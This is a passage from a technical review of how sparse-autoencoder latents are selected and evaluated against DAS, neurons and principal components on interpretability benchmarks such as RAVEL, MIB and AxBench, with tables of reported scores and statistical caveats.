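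In larger models the difference in freedom is enormous. For RAVEL, Mueller and colleagues let DAS learn a subspace with an eighth as many dimensions as the activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B this means 288 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Choosing such a subspace involves

288 × (2,304 − 288) = 580,608

free numbers, after discounting rotations within the subspace, which don't affect the swap. A mask over the neurons has 2,304 numbers, or about 250 times fewer, and each ends up near 0 or 1. The numbers in DAS can take any value, so the counting argument gives no finite limit unless one also fixes their precision.

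An SAE also has many continuous parameters, about 151 million in the decoder alone for an SAE with 65,536 latents. The SAE learned them by reconstructing activations, without using the answers about countries, and the mask doesn't change them. DAS uses those answers to learn its directions.

DAS can generalise even when it has enough free numbers to memorise its training data. In the multiple-choice task of Mueller and colleagues, DAS learned 16 directions for the position of the correct answer from about 300 examples. In Gemma-2-2B, that is 36,608 free numbers, more than enough to memorise 300 answers. DAS still scored at least 93% on new questions, where memorised answers would be little help, at the best layer in each of the three models tested.

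DAS therefore tests whether the activation vector stores the variable in a separable form at all, a question that comes before whether the SAE's dictionary contains it. Chaudhary and Geiger point out that an SAE whose latents span the same subspaces could match the DAS score. Where the SAE scores lower, part of the gap may be due to DAS having fitted its directions to the task.

### Whether "unsupervised" is a fair name

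Papers that evaluate SAEs with labels or answer keys still call SAEs unsupervised, which is accurate if the word describes how the dictionary was learned. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes unsupervised dictionary learning as a search for directions without a predefined list of properties. Mueller and colleagues use "unsupervised" for methods, including SAEs and principal component analysis, that provide features without access to a causal model of the task.

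One argument for this usage is that a few latents can predict a concept well even though nobody trained the SAE to isolate it, a point Karvonen and colleagues stress when they explain sparse probing. If one latent out of 65,536 is enough, the labels contributed at most 16 bits, and the SAE learned most of what is needed to detect the concept during unlabelled training.

The same literature also supports the view that "unsupervised" is a misleading word for the score. Huang and colleagues introduced their probe because an unsupervised method does not produce features with obvious meanings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* likewise treats matching active latents to the model's features as a task that needs further evaluation. Mueller and colleagues are the most explicit, stating that their masks use the causal model "as a source of supervision". None of these papers argues for dropping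 the word, but all describe a further step between the unsupervised dictionary and a claim about a named concept.

Even the dictionary sometimes depends partly on the task. Huang and colleagues trained their SAEs without labels, but they chose training sentences that mention the benchmark's entities.

It is best to apply the word "unsupervised" to the dictionary and not to the score. SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) comes close to this, since it calls the SAEs unsupervised but calls tests such as SCR and sparse probing "supervised metrics". A RAVEL result from a mask would then be reported as the score of an unsupervised dictionary with supervised selection, along with the number of training pairs.

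Mueller and colleagues find it unsurprising that DAS does best, because it is the only method in their comparison that learns its features with supervision. This is a fair explanation as far as the directions are concerned, but the SAE masks for RAVEL were also trained with supervision, on about 30,000 pairs of the same kind. The RAVEL comparison is therefore between using supervision to learn directions and using it to select latents.

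## How far scores move when only the selection changes

How much the choice of selection procedure matters depends on whether a new procedure moves the scores of all SAEs together or changes their order. Suppose three SAEs get these invented scores:

| Selection procedure | SAE 1 | SAE 2 | SAE 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Attribution | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
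| Learned mask | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Selecting latents by attribution instead of descriptions raises every score by 0.15 and doesn't change the SAEs' ranking. Switching from attribution to a mask changes the scores again and moves SAE 1 from last to first. Someone choosing which SAE to use needs only the ranking, but a claim that an SAE separates country from language, or nearly matches DAS, depends on the scores themselves.

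### Filtering latents by their output score

The best-known evidence on score levels comes from steering. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each latent two scores, both based on the tokens that its decoder direction promotes. To find these tokens, they normalise the direction, multiply it by the model's unembedding matrix, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest values.

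The *input score* measures whether the latent fires on the tokens it promotes. Arad and colleagues take 20 to 100 passages on which the latent fires strongly and pick the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of these picked tokens that are among the 20 tokens the latent promotes.

The *output score* measures whether raising the latent makes the model produce those tokens. Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the strongest activation of any latent there. They then find which of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of size |V|, then

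P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

output score = P(after the change) − P(before)

Gemma-2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the score's first factor is above 0.99 even for a token ranked 1,000th. In practice, the score is therefore close to the increase in probability.

One latent at layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering with it did not visibly change the topic, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

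To see how common each type is, Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in total. Most scored near zero on at least one of the two measures. Latents in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Both scores were low in the layers between.

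They then steered with the sampled latents on 50 short prompts and counted how often the 20 promoted tokens appeared in each continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 with all the latents and 1.1 to 1.4 with only those whose output score was at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size did not significantly raise the average. Part of the improvement came from layer depth, since the later layers alone averaged about 0.8 without a filter. The test is also somewhat circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

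AxBench gives a more independent test, because a judge model rates whether the response contains the concept. Arad and colleagues used its 500 concepts at each of two layers of Gemma-2-9B. They tuned the steering strength on five instructions per concept and scored the responses to five others. These are the steering scores, on the scale from 0 to 2:

| Latents used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
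| All, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, as Arad and colleagues measured | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, which compares their filtered scores with the scores Wu and colleagues had published. Those ratios are 2.9 at layer 20 and 3.4 at layer 31. Comparing the filtered scores with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run changes only the selection, and the improvement is then 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31.

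The rest of the improvement appeared before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that it came from different instructions or from instability in the judge's ratings. They also replace the activation vector with the SAE's edited reconstruction, whereas in AxBench, Wu and colleagues add the decoder direction to the original vector.

Even the 1.9-fold gain comes from keeping the concepts for which steering works, without finding a better latent for any of them, so it is not quite what a benchmark user would get from better selection. AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so removing a latent also removes its concept from the average. In the random sample, a threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60% of the latents. A researcher who has to find latents for longitude can't drop longitude just because the first candidate has a low output score. She can use the score to choose among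 several candidates, but this experiment did not test that.

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2025) later proposed another criterion, Δ Token Confidence, which measures how much amplifying a latent changes the model's next-token distribution. The paper reports a 52.52% relative gain in steering performance over selection by output score. Such a gain can be modest in absolute terms, since it would raise a score of 0.30 on AxBench's scale only to 0.46. Still, it suggests that choosing latents better can improve steering beyond what selection by output score achieves.

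Steering and the interventions in causal benchmarks both change latents and look at the model's output, but the changes differ in size and location. On AxBench, Arad and colleagues tried additions of up to 100 times the strongest activation, while an interchange intervention uses only values that occur on real inputs. In RAVEL, the change also happens at the city's name, and later layers have to move information about the country to the end of the prompt. A latent can be important for this without directly promoting any particular word. SAEBench runs its Gemma-2-2B tests at layer 12 of 26, in the half of the model where output scores were mostly near zero, so filtering by output score there could discard the latents that change the answer.

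### Why firing patterns do not settle an effect

The difference between latents that detect a concept and latents that drive the output has a mathematical basis. Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, no statistic computed from activations and outputs on ordinary prompts determines what an intervention will do. Such statistics include mean differences, correlations and probe weights.

Two latents that always fire together are enough to show the problem. Call them G and K, and let m be the model's preference for "France". Here are two possible models, with invented numbers:

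| Input | G | K | m if the model uses G (m = 3G) | m if the model uses K (m = 3K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris with G set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The first two rows are identical for both models, so any statistic computed from them is too. Setting G to zero removes the preference in one model but has no effect in the other. The difference doesn't show up on ordinary prompts because each contains either both G and K or neither.

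The general proof builds such a pair for any model. Let F(x) be the output for an activation vector x, and let x₁ be one of the observed vectors. Choose a direction ζ that is perpendicular to every difference between observed vectors, and define

F′(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

The added term is zero on every observed prompt, so F and F′ give the same outputs there. After an edit that adds Δ to the activation, their outputs differ by ζ · Δ. If Δ points partly outside the directions in which the observed vectors vary, we can choose ζ to make this difference any number. The observed data therefore determine neither the size nor the sign of the edit's effect.

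Observed activation vectors usually leave most directions uncovered. Guo and colleagues group their test prompts by task, correct answer and length. No group has more than eleven prompts, so the activation vectors in a group can vary in at most ten dimensions, out of a total of between 768 and 4,096. Almost all of a steering edit typically lies outside those ten dimensions.

More varied prompts would cover more dimensions, so the small groups make the problem look worse than a large corpus would. The proof also treats F′ as a possible model, although training may never produce one like it. Firing patterns could therefore predict effects well in practice, though this isn't guaranteed, and only experiments can show how well.

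### Predicting single ablations

Guo and colleagues ran such experiments on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks include recalling capitals and languages, giving antonyms, continuing a pattern and adding numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to find candidate latents and a separate 1,755 to measure effects on the log-probability of the correct answer.

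Guo and colleagues used FDFI to find candidates. It estimates how important each latent is for predicting the output, accounting for correlations between latents, and uses only activations and outputs, without any intervention. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Setting FDFI's top-ranked latent to zero barely changed that probability. Setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activation vector only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it shows only that such a result is possible.

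The systematic test set one candidate at a time to zero at every token except the first and compared the real change with two predictions. The gradient prediction comes from attribution patching, computed separately for each prompt. The probe prediction comes from a regression of the output on how strongly the activation at the last token points along the latent's decoder direction. The table gives the share of non-zero effects whose sign each prediction got right, and the within-task correlation between the gradient prediction and the real effect.

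| Model | Gradient: correct sign | Probe: correct sign | Gradient: correlation with effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 |

On the two Gemma models, the gradient predicted the direction of a latent's effect much more reliably than its size. Selecting the latents with the largest estimated effects depends on size, so the 91–93% figure overstates how well attribution would work for that kind of selection.

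The probe's results look worse than guessing, which would be right about half the time. This is partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about 30–37% of the candidates had a noticeable attribution but a probe prediction of practically zero. Almost none of these ever fired at the last token.

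A follow-up analysis removed most of this handicap by averaging each latent's score over all the tokens. The probe then almost always predicted some change, and its sign disagreed with the attribution for about 16% of candidates on Llama-3.1-8B, 34–40% on GPT-2 and 46–54% on the Gemma models. Averaged over the whole prompt, the probe therefore predicts the sign about as well as chance on Gemma and better than chance on the other two. These figures compare the probe with attribution instead of the measured effect, but attribution usually had the right sign.

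In Xie and Al-Moubayed's GPT-2 experiment, probe weights carried some information about the direction of a latent's effect. Their correlation with the signed effect of raising the latent was 0.41, compared with −0.05 for attribution to the same probe. The attribution figure may be so low partly because attribution doesn't match what the intervention did. For a linear probe, a latent's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activation and its average activation on a background sample. Averaged over many sentences, that difference can be close to zero and either positive or negative. The intervention always raised the latent, so the raw weight is the more natural predictor of its effect.

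Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared attributions for individual sentences with an average over all sentences. Among latents active on a sentence, the sentence's own attributions predicted the direction of ablation effects better than the average did. With the linear probe, the correlation was 0.14 for the sentence's own attributions and −0.31 for the average. The average predicted the size of the effects about as well with the linear probe and better with the neural-network probe. Averaging attributions to select one fixed set of latents for all inputs may therefore lose information about the direction of effects, but not necessarily about their size.

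### Comparing six ways to select a set

Guo and colleagues compared six selection rules on the same SAEs, with the same number of latents per task, at most ten. Five rules use only activations and outputs. The sixth picks the set with the largest total attribution. They selected latents for each rule using four fifths of the test prompts, except for FDFI, which used the separate selection prompts. They then set the selected latents to zero on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every fifth.

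The table's second column gives the average size of the change in the answer's log-probability, in standard deviations. These values are calculated from the means and differences that Guo and colleagues report. The other columns compare each rule with attribution over 28 combinations of model and task.

| Rule | Average effect | Attribution larger in | 95% interval for attribution's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
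| Attribution | 1.07 | – | – |
| FDFI | 0.58 | 23 of 28 | −0.18 to 1.44 |
| Mean difference | 0.35 | 24 of 28 | 0.06 to 1.80 |
| Rank test | 0.14 | 28 of 28 | 0.28 to 2.12 |
| Correlation | 0.12 | 28 of 28 | 0.29 to 2.15 |
| Probe weight | 0.01 | 28 of 28 | 0.37 to 2.30 |

The average effect ranges from almost nothing to more than one standard deviation when only the selection of latents changes and the SAE, tasks and set size stay fixed. Anyone who tested only the latents with the largest probe weights would conclude that these SAEs contain nothing that affects the answer. Those latents probably fired rarely on the held-out prompts, since zeroing them changed the activation vector less than zeroing any other selection did.

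Attribution's lead over FDFI is uncertain because the interval includes zero, and on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had the larger effect. Attribution's lead over the mean difference is not statistically significant after correcting for five comparisons. Much of the average also comes from Gemma-2-9B, where attribution's effect was 2.17, compared with about 0.3 to 0.5 on the other models. Guo and colleagues planned this comparison before running it, but after seeing their aggregate results.

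The comparison also favours attribution by design, because the attribution rule maximises an estimate of the total effect on the answer, which is what the test measures. The other rules select latents that vary with the output, and may include some whose effects on it cancel out. The size of the effect is also only half of what RAVEL measures. A set of latents that damages every answer about Paris would do well on this test but have low Isolation.

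Attribution's advantage shrinks as the edit gets larger. In another analysis, Guo and colleagues tested how often each statistic gave its top rank to the latent with the largest steering response among FDFI's candidates. With small steps of one standard deviation, attribution picked that latent in all 28 cases, FDFI in 4 and the probe weight in 2. A random choice would be right in about 3. Attribution was right in 16 cases when the step equalled the latent's maximum activation, and in 5 when it was five times the maximum. Swaps in RAVEL rarely exceed the maximum because they use values from real inputs, so attribution should be more useful for RAVEL than for strong steering.

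### When a judge changed little

The choice of latents mattered less when Karvonen and colleagues (2024) added a language-model judge to the selection for SHIFT and TPP. They first ranked latents by probe attribution. For each latent on the list, they gave the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five passages where the latent fired most strongly and the five tokens it promoted most. The judge then rated how closely the latent was related to each concept, from 0 to 4.

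A rating of 4 means that most of the passages and tokens clearly concern the concept. A rating of 1 requires only a distant link between the concept and a single token. Karvonen and colleagues counted a latent as related if it was rated 1 or higher. The judge's ratings agreed only moderately with human labels.

Across SAEs, the scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81 for SHIFT and 0.88 for TPP, which is evidence that the filter mostly preserved the ranking of SAEs. Correlation doesn't measure how much the judge raised or lowered scores overall, because it would still be 1 if the judge had halved every score.

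The ranking was also not fully stable. A correlation of 0.81 means one set of scores accounts for about 66% of the variation in the other, and 0.88 means about 77%. The SAEs differed widely in design and sparsity, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Two SAEs with similar scores could still swap ranks.

The effect was small partly because the two selections were similar. Both began with the same attribution ranking, and the judge could only remove latents from the list. The judge also had a low threshold and accepted most of the latents selected with the gender probe. Replacing attribution with a search of descriptions would change the list far more. The result therefore supports leaving out the judge when an evaluator already selects by attribution, as SAEBench does, but it is weak evidence that the choice between attribution and other procedures is unimportant.

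The judge mattered more for the SAE with random weights, which did relatively well on TPP without it. Scores with and without the judge began to agree only after training had made the SAE sparser. Even if a filter hardly changes the ranking of trained SAEs, it can still help identify an SAE that should have failed.

The 2024 paper also varied where the selected latents could come from. A biased classifier on Pythia-70M had an accuracy of 59% on profession. Removing gender latents raised this to 88% when Karvonen and colleagues could use standard SAEs at the embedding and at layers 0 to 4. Accuracy was 86% with only the embedding SAE, and 79% with only the SAEs on the main activation vector at layers 3 and 4. Restricting the pool therefore lowered accuracy by up to nine points for standard SAEs, but a single TopK SAE at layer 4, which is a better design, reached 90%.

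### The number of latents

Even with one selection rule, the evaluator has to decide how many latents to keep. For SCR and TPP, Karvonen and colleagues found a ranking of SAE designs with 5 to 50 latents that did not hold at 500, the largest of their six set sizes. This is the clearest case in which a change in selection altered the ranking of designs as well as their scores.

They do not explain the breakdown beyond noting that 500 latents are too many for a person to inspect. One likely reason is that the rule has to select unrelated latents once it has used the relevant ones. If an SAE represents gender with 30 latents, a set of 500 includes 470 others, and zeroing these can damage the information about profession that SCR is supposed to preserve. The score then depends on the amount of damage, which differs between SAE designs.

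Set size can also bias comparisons between small and large SAEs. For most designs in SAEBench, SCR scores fell as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Twenty latents make up 0.5% of the smaller dictionary but 0.03% of the larger one, so the larger SAE might score lower only because the set is too small for it. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by comparing SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents at all six set sizes, and most designs still scored lower with the larger dictionary. The exceptions were the basic ReLU design and Matryoshka SAEs, which learn concepts at several levels of generality. The fixed set size therefore does not explain the whole decline. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split a concept into more specific latents.

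In interchange interventions, selecting more latents usually raises the Cause score and lowers the Isolation score. Disentangle is the average of the two, so these changes can cancel, and a stable Disentangle score across set sizes is poor evidence that size made no difference.

### The reconstruction error term

The error term changes the score of a fixed set of latents, even though it is not part of the selection. Karvonen and colleagues omit it from RAVEL because including it often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02, and it lowered the Cause score too.

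A likely reason is that the error term for Paris stays in place during the swap. If that term contains some of the information about the country, it keeps pushing the model towards "France" whichever latents the researcher swaps. Leaving the term out removes that push and raises the Cause score, so the SAE scores better partly because some of the information it failed to capture is gone.

A difference of 0.02 is small compared with the gaps between selection rules, but it is about 20 times the standard deviation of 0.001 that Chanin measured between repeated runs on one SAE. Leaving out the error term may also change how SAEs rank. An SAE that reconstructs almost perfectly has almost no error term to leave out, while one that reconstructs poorly could score higher because leftover information about Paris is removed, or lower because the rest of the vector is damaged. Karvonen and colleagues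 report only the typical size of the change, so it is unclear whether any two SAEs would change order.

### No direct comparison on RAVEL

Huang and colleagues selected latents for RAVEL with a linear probe, while Karvonen and colleagues, Chaudhary and Geiger, and Mueller and colleagues trained masks. The largest gap in this evidence is that none of them reports RAVEL's Cause and Isolation scores for both a probe and a mask on the same SAE.

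Their published scores don't show how much selection alone changes the result. Huang and colleagues reported an average of 48.6% on unseen entities, and the SAE that Chanin tested with SAEBench's mask had a Disentangle score of 0.706, which is 22 points higher. But the two results differ in the language model, the SAE, the entities and the attributes as well as the selection method, so either the probe or the SAE could have caused the lower score.

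The closest substitute for a direct test on RAVEL comes from the indirect-object task, where the newer SAEs that Makelov and colleagues tested did better when latents were chosen freely from the active ones than when they were chosen by F1 score. Like the results of Guo and colleagues, this shows that selection by firing can understate what an SAE contains. These studies don't measure how large the effect is on RAVEL, or whether a different selector would change the ranking of SAE designs there.

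## Comparing latents with neurons, principal components and supervised directions

Most experiments in the previous section keep the SAE fixed and change how its latents are selected. Judging the latents themselves requires keeping the selection procedure fixed and changing the units. MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, does this in its causal variable track.

An entry in this track consists of a function that maps a hidden vector to a set of units, the function's inverse, and the indices of the units that represent the variable. It can also specify a token that varies by prompt. The benchmark's other track is about finding the parts of a model that perform a task, and does not concern SAEs.

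### The same mask for different units

Mueller and colleagues train the same kind of mask over neurons, principal components and SAE latents. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along each, and computing them requires no labels. The SAE latents come from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. DAS learns its own directions without a mask, and the full-vector baseline replaces the whole activation vector.

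Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, write the swap in a form that fits most of these units:

x′ = πx(source) + (I − π)x(base)

Here π is a matrix that keeps part of a vector and removes the rest. For neurons, π has ones on the diagonal at the selected positions and zeros everywhere else. For principal components u₁, u₂, …, π is the sum of uᵢuᵢᵀ over the selected components. DAS learns the directions that π keeps, and the full-vector baseline sets π = I.

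SAE latents do not fit this form, because they outnumber the dimensions of the vector, their decoder directions overlap and the encoder is non-linear. Swapping every neuron, or a complete set of principal components, gives exactly the full-vector baseline, but swapping every latent does not, because the SAE reconstructs the vector imperfectly.

A mask over neurons can work even when no single neuron represents the concept. Suppose a model with four neurons stores the country along v = (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and the language along the perpendicular direction w = (0.2, 0.4, −0.4, −0.8). Swapping the first two neurons transfers 0.8² + 0.4² = 80% of the difference in country and 0.2² + 0.4² = 20% of the difference in language. Some of each difference also leaks into the other direction, since 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32. The model may still answer "Japan" and "French", because each answer only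 has to score higher than the alternatives. DAS could find v, and swapping along v would transfer all of the difference in country and none of the difference in language.

### What counts as a correct answer

For most tasks, the score is the share of pairs on which the language model's answer after the swap matches the causal model's answer when its variable is set to the source's value. Mueller and colleagues drop pairs on which the language model is wrong without any intervention.

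The multiple-choice task, MCQA, shows what this demands. Each question states the colour of an object and then asks for it, with four lettered options. The proposed causal model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter there, so position and letter are separate variables. Suppose the base question has options A to D and the answer is D, in fourth place. Mueller and colleagues pair it with three kinds of source question:

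| Source question | Its own answer | Expected after swapping the position | Expected after swapping the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options A–D, right one second | B | B | B |
| Options K–N, right one fourth | N | D | N |
| Options K–N, right one second | L | B | L |

If the three kinds count equally, a swap that changes nothing scores 0% on the letter and 33% on position, because the expected answer for position in the second row is D. Replacing the whole vector at the last token, in a late layer where the model's answer letter is already determined, makes the model output the source's own answer. This scores 100% on the letter and 33% on position. A method can therefore score perfectly on the letter without separating the two variables.

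### Multiple-choice results

These are the published accuracies in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. ARC uses the same causal model on school science questions from its easy subset.

| Task, variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE latents | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA, position, Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
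| MCQA, position, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| MCQA, letter, Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| MCQA, letter, Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| ARC, position, Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| ARC, position, Llama-3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| ARC, letter, Gemma-2 | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
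| ARC, letter, Llama-3.1 | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |

The SAE latents score below neurons in all eight rows, on both measures. DAS has the highest average everywhere.

Principal components do much worse on MCQA than on ARC. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because MCQA has only about 100 training examples. The mathematics of PCA supports this explanation, because n vectors span at most n − 1 dimensions after their mean is subtracted. A few hundred activation vectors therefore cannot yield all 2,304 principal components for Gemma-2-2B. On the easy ARC subset, which has 2,251 training questions, principal components do about as well as neurons.

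### RAVEL and addition

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* gives the following baselines for RAVEL, in the same format:

| Attribute and model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE latents | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country, Gemma-2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Language, Gemma-2 | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
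| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

SAE latents score closer to neurons here, averaging one to four points lower. But half of the prompts query an attribute that should stay the same, so a swap that changes nothing would score about 50. Averaged over layers, the SAE latents for country score no higher than that, and DAS scores only seven or eight points higher.

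The project page by Mueller and colleagues lists the continent in Gemma-2 as the one exception to their finding that SAE latents are no better than neurons. The table above provides little support for this exception. Neurons score higher on average, and the SAE leads by one point at the best layer. With 1,000 test pairs, a score near 70 has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

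The addition task concerns the carried 1. In 17 + 75 the ones digits produce a carry, and in 11 + 71 they don't, so giving the first sum the second's carry should change its answer from 92 to 82. Half of the pairs are built like this and always require a change. The other half use random sources and require one about half the time. Changing nothing therefore scores 25%, and reversing the carry regardless of the source would score 75%.

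In the published table, DAS averages 56 on Gemma-2 and reaches 69 at its best layer, while neurons and SAE latents both average 42 and reach 56. On Llama-3.1, DAS averages 54, neurons 47 and SAE latents 38, with best-layer scores of 65, 58 and 55. Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success and suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it non-linearly. If so, we can learn little about SAEs from the tie on Gemma-2.

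The baselines for Gemma-2 are also uncertain. The shared task report lists DAS at 31 (35) for the same variable, below neurons at 33 (43), and does not explain why this differs from the published 56 (69). The 25-point gap between the two DAS results is larger than most of the gaps between kinds of unit.

The published addition scores include both an SAE and a neuron baseline for 16 combinations of model and variable. The SAE latents never have the higher average. At the best layer, they score one point higher than neurons in two combinations and tie in one. All 16 involve Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B, because the benchmark has no SAE baseline for its other two models.

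### The layer and token as a further selection

Comparing methods by their average score across layers can lead to a different conclusion than comparing them by their best layer. On Qwen-2.5, a mask over neurons averages 46 for the MCQA letter and DAS averages 86, but their best layers score 94 and 95. The two methods are therefore about equally good for intervening at a single layer, but DAS is much better for following the letter through the model.

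In the ARC row for the letter in Gemma-2, DAS has the best average, but at the best layer it scores 94, behind neurons, principal components and the full vector. The full vector scores 100 there because the last token in late layers holds little that the swap must preserve. The best layer is therefore a poor test of units for the letter. It is more informative for position, where the full vector scores 77 and DAS scores 93 on MCQA in Gemma-2.

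The average has a different weakness, which is that it includes layers where the model does not hold the variable at the tested token, so no choice of units could succeed. The average therefore depends on both how well the units isolate the variable and how many layers hold it. A plot of accuracy by layer avoids both problems.

Picking the best layer after seeing the scores also inflates the reported accuracy. The MCQA test set has 50 questions. If each supplied one independent pair, the measured accuracy of a layer with a true accuracy of 65% would have a standard error of 6.7 points. With 26 such layers and independent errors, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. The real inflation is smaller because layers share test questions and each question can appear in several pairs. Even so, differences of a few points between best layers on MCQA deserve little weight.

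The choice of token can depend on knowing the answer. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues test the last token and the token of the correct letter, which can be located only by knowing which option is right. In the indirect-object task, they searched over four attention heads to find the best alignment for the full-vector baseline, so even a method with no trained parameters can benefit from selection.

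### What the shared mask leaves unequal

The mask gives neurons, principal components and latents the same kind of supervision. It does not give them the same chance of success.

In all eight multiple-choice rows, the SAE's best layer scores lower than the full vector's best layer. This is surprising because the mask can select every latent, which should come close to replacing the whole vector. On ARC, which has 1,188 test questions, the gap is 4 to 11 points, too large to attribute to chance. Either the SAE fails to reconstruct something the model uses, or training did not find a mask as good as one that selects every latent.

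When swapping the latents selected by a trained mask does worse than swapping the full vector, the cause could be the mask training or the autoencoder's reconstruction. A researcher can tell which by swapping all the latents, which requires no training. If this works as well as swapping the full vector, the mask training is the cause. If it falls short by the same amount as the masked swap, the reconstruction is the cause.

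MIB's framework assumes an invertible function, and an SAE is invertible only if its error term ε is kept along with the latents. The paper's main text does not specify whether the SAE baseline adds ε back after a swap. If it does, swapping every latent gives x̂(source) + ε(base), so part of the base input remains. If it does not, the result is x̂(source), and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct is lost. Running the baseline with an empty mask would show which it does, because x stays unchanged only if ε is added back.

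An SAE has many more units than the 2,304 neurons of Gemma-2-2B. The extra candidates for the mask could help the SAE, although the earlier count of possible selections showed that the number of latents active on a task matters more than the total number. Having more candidates could also hurt when the training set is small. A latent that fires on 2% of questions would be active in about two of MCQA's 110 training questions, too few to show reliably whether the mask should include it.

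The published tables don't give the sizes of the selected sets. A neuron mask that replaces most of the vector, as the country mask did in GPT-2 small, may score well partly because it is close to the full-vector baseline. But size can't be the whole explanation in MIB, because the neuron masks beat the full vector for position by 5 to 10 points at the best layer and by more on average.

Mueller and colleagues say they did not search hyperparameters exhaustively for any baseline and that there is probably room for improvement. More tuning could raise the scores of both neurons and latents. It might help latents more, but nobody has measured this on MIB.

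These results are therefore good evidence that someone who takes a public SAE and trains this mask on a known variable should not expect to beat a mask over neurons. They are weaker evidence about whether SAE directions match the model's variables, since poor reconstruction or undertrained masks could produce the same scores. Mueller and colleagues stay close to the practical conclusion, saying that the benchmark challenges the usefulness of SAEs for known causal variables.

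### Later entries

The 2025 shared task drew one team to this track, led by Lea Hirlimann. It entered two extensions of DAS and no SAE. The non-linear version passes the features through a small neural network during training:

h = GeLU(W₁x)

x̂ = tanh(W₂h)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and tanh squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. The simpler "orthogonal" version keeps only the tanh. Here are the results for Llama-3.1 on RAVEL, with the SAE baseline for comparison:

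| Attribute | SAE latents | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 64 (72) | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 50 (57) | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 55 (57) | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |

DAS, the previous skyline, beat the SAE by an average of 8 points on country. The new methods widened that gap to 20, so supervised training could achieve more than DAS had shown. The gains did not extend to every task, since on addition the orthogonal version averaged 53, one point below DAS.

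The organisers warn that highly expressive non-linear methods can find almost any variable, including one the model does not have, and they ask for more controls. The extra network is active only in training, so the warning applies less strongly if the tested swap is linear, but training could still have built the variable into the directions. The two versions score similarly, which is mildly reassuring because the simpler one has much less capacity to create a variable the model lacks.

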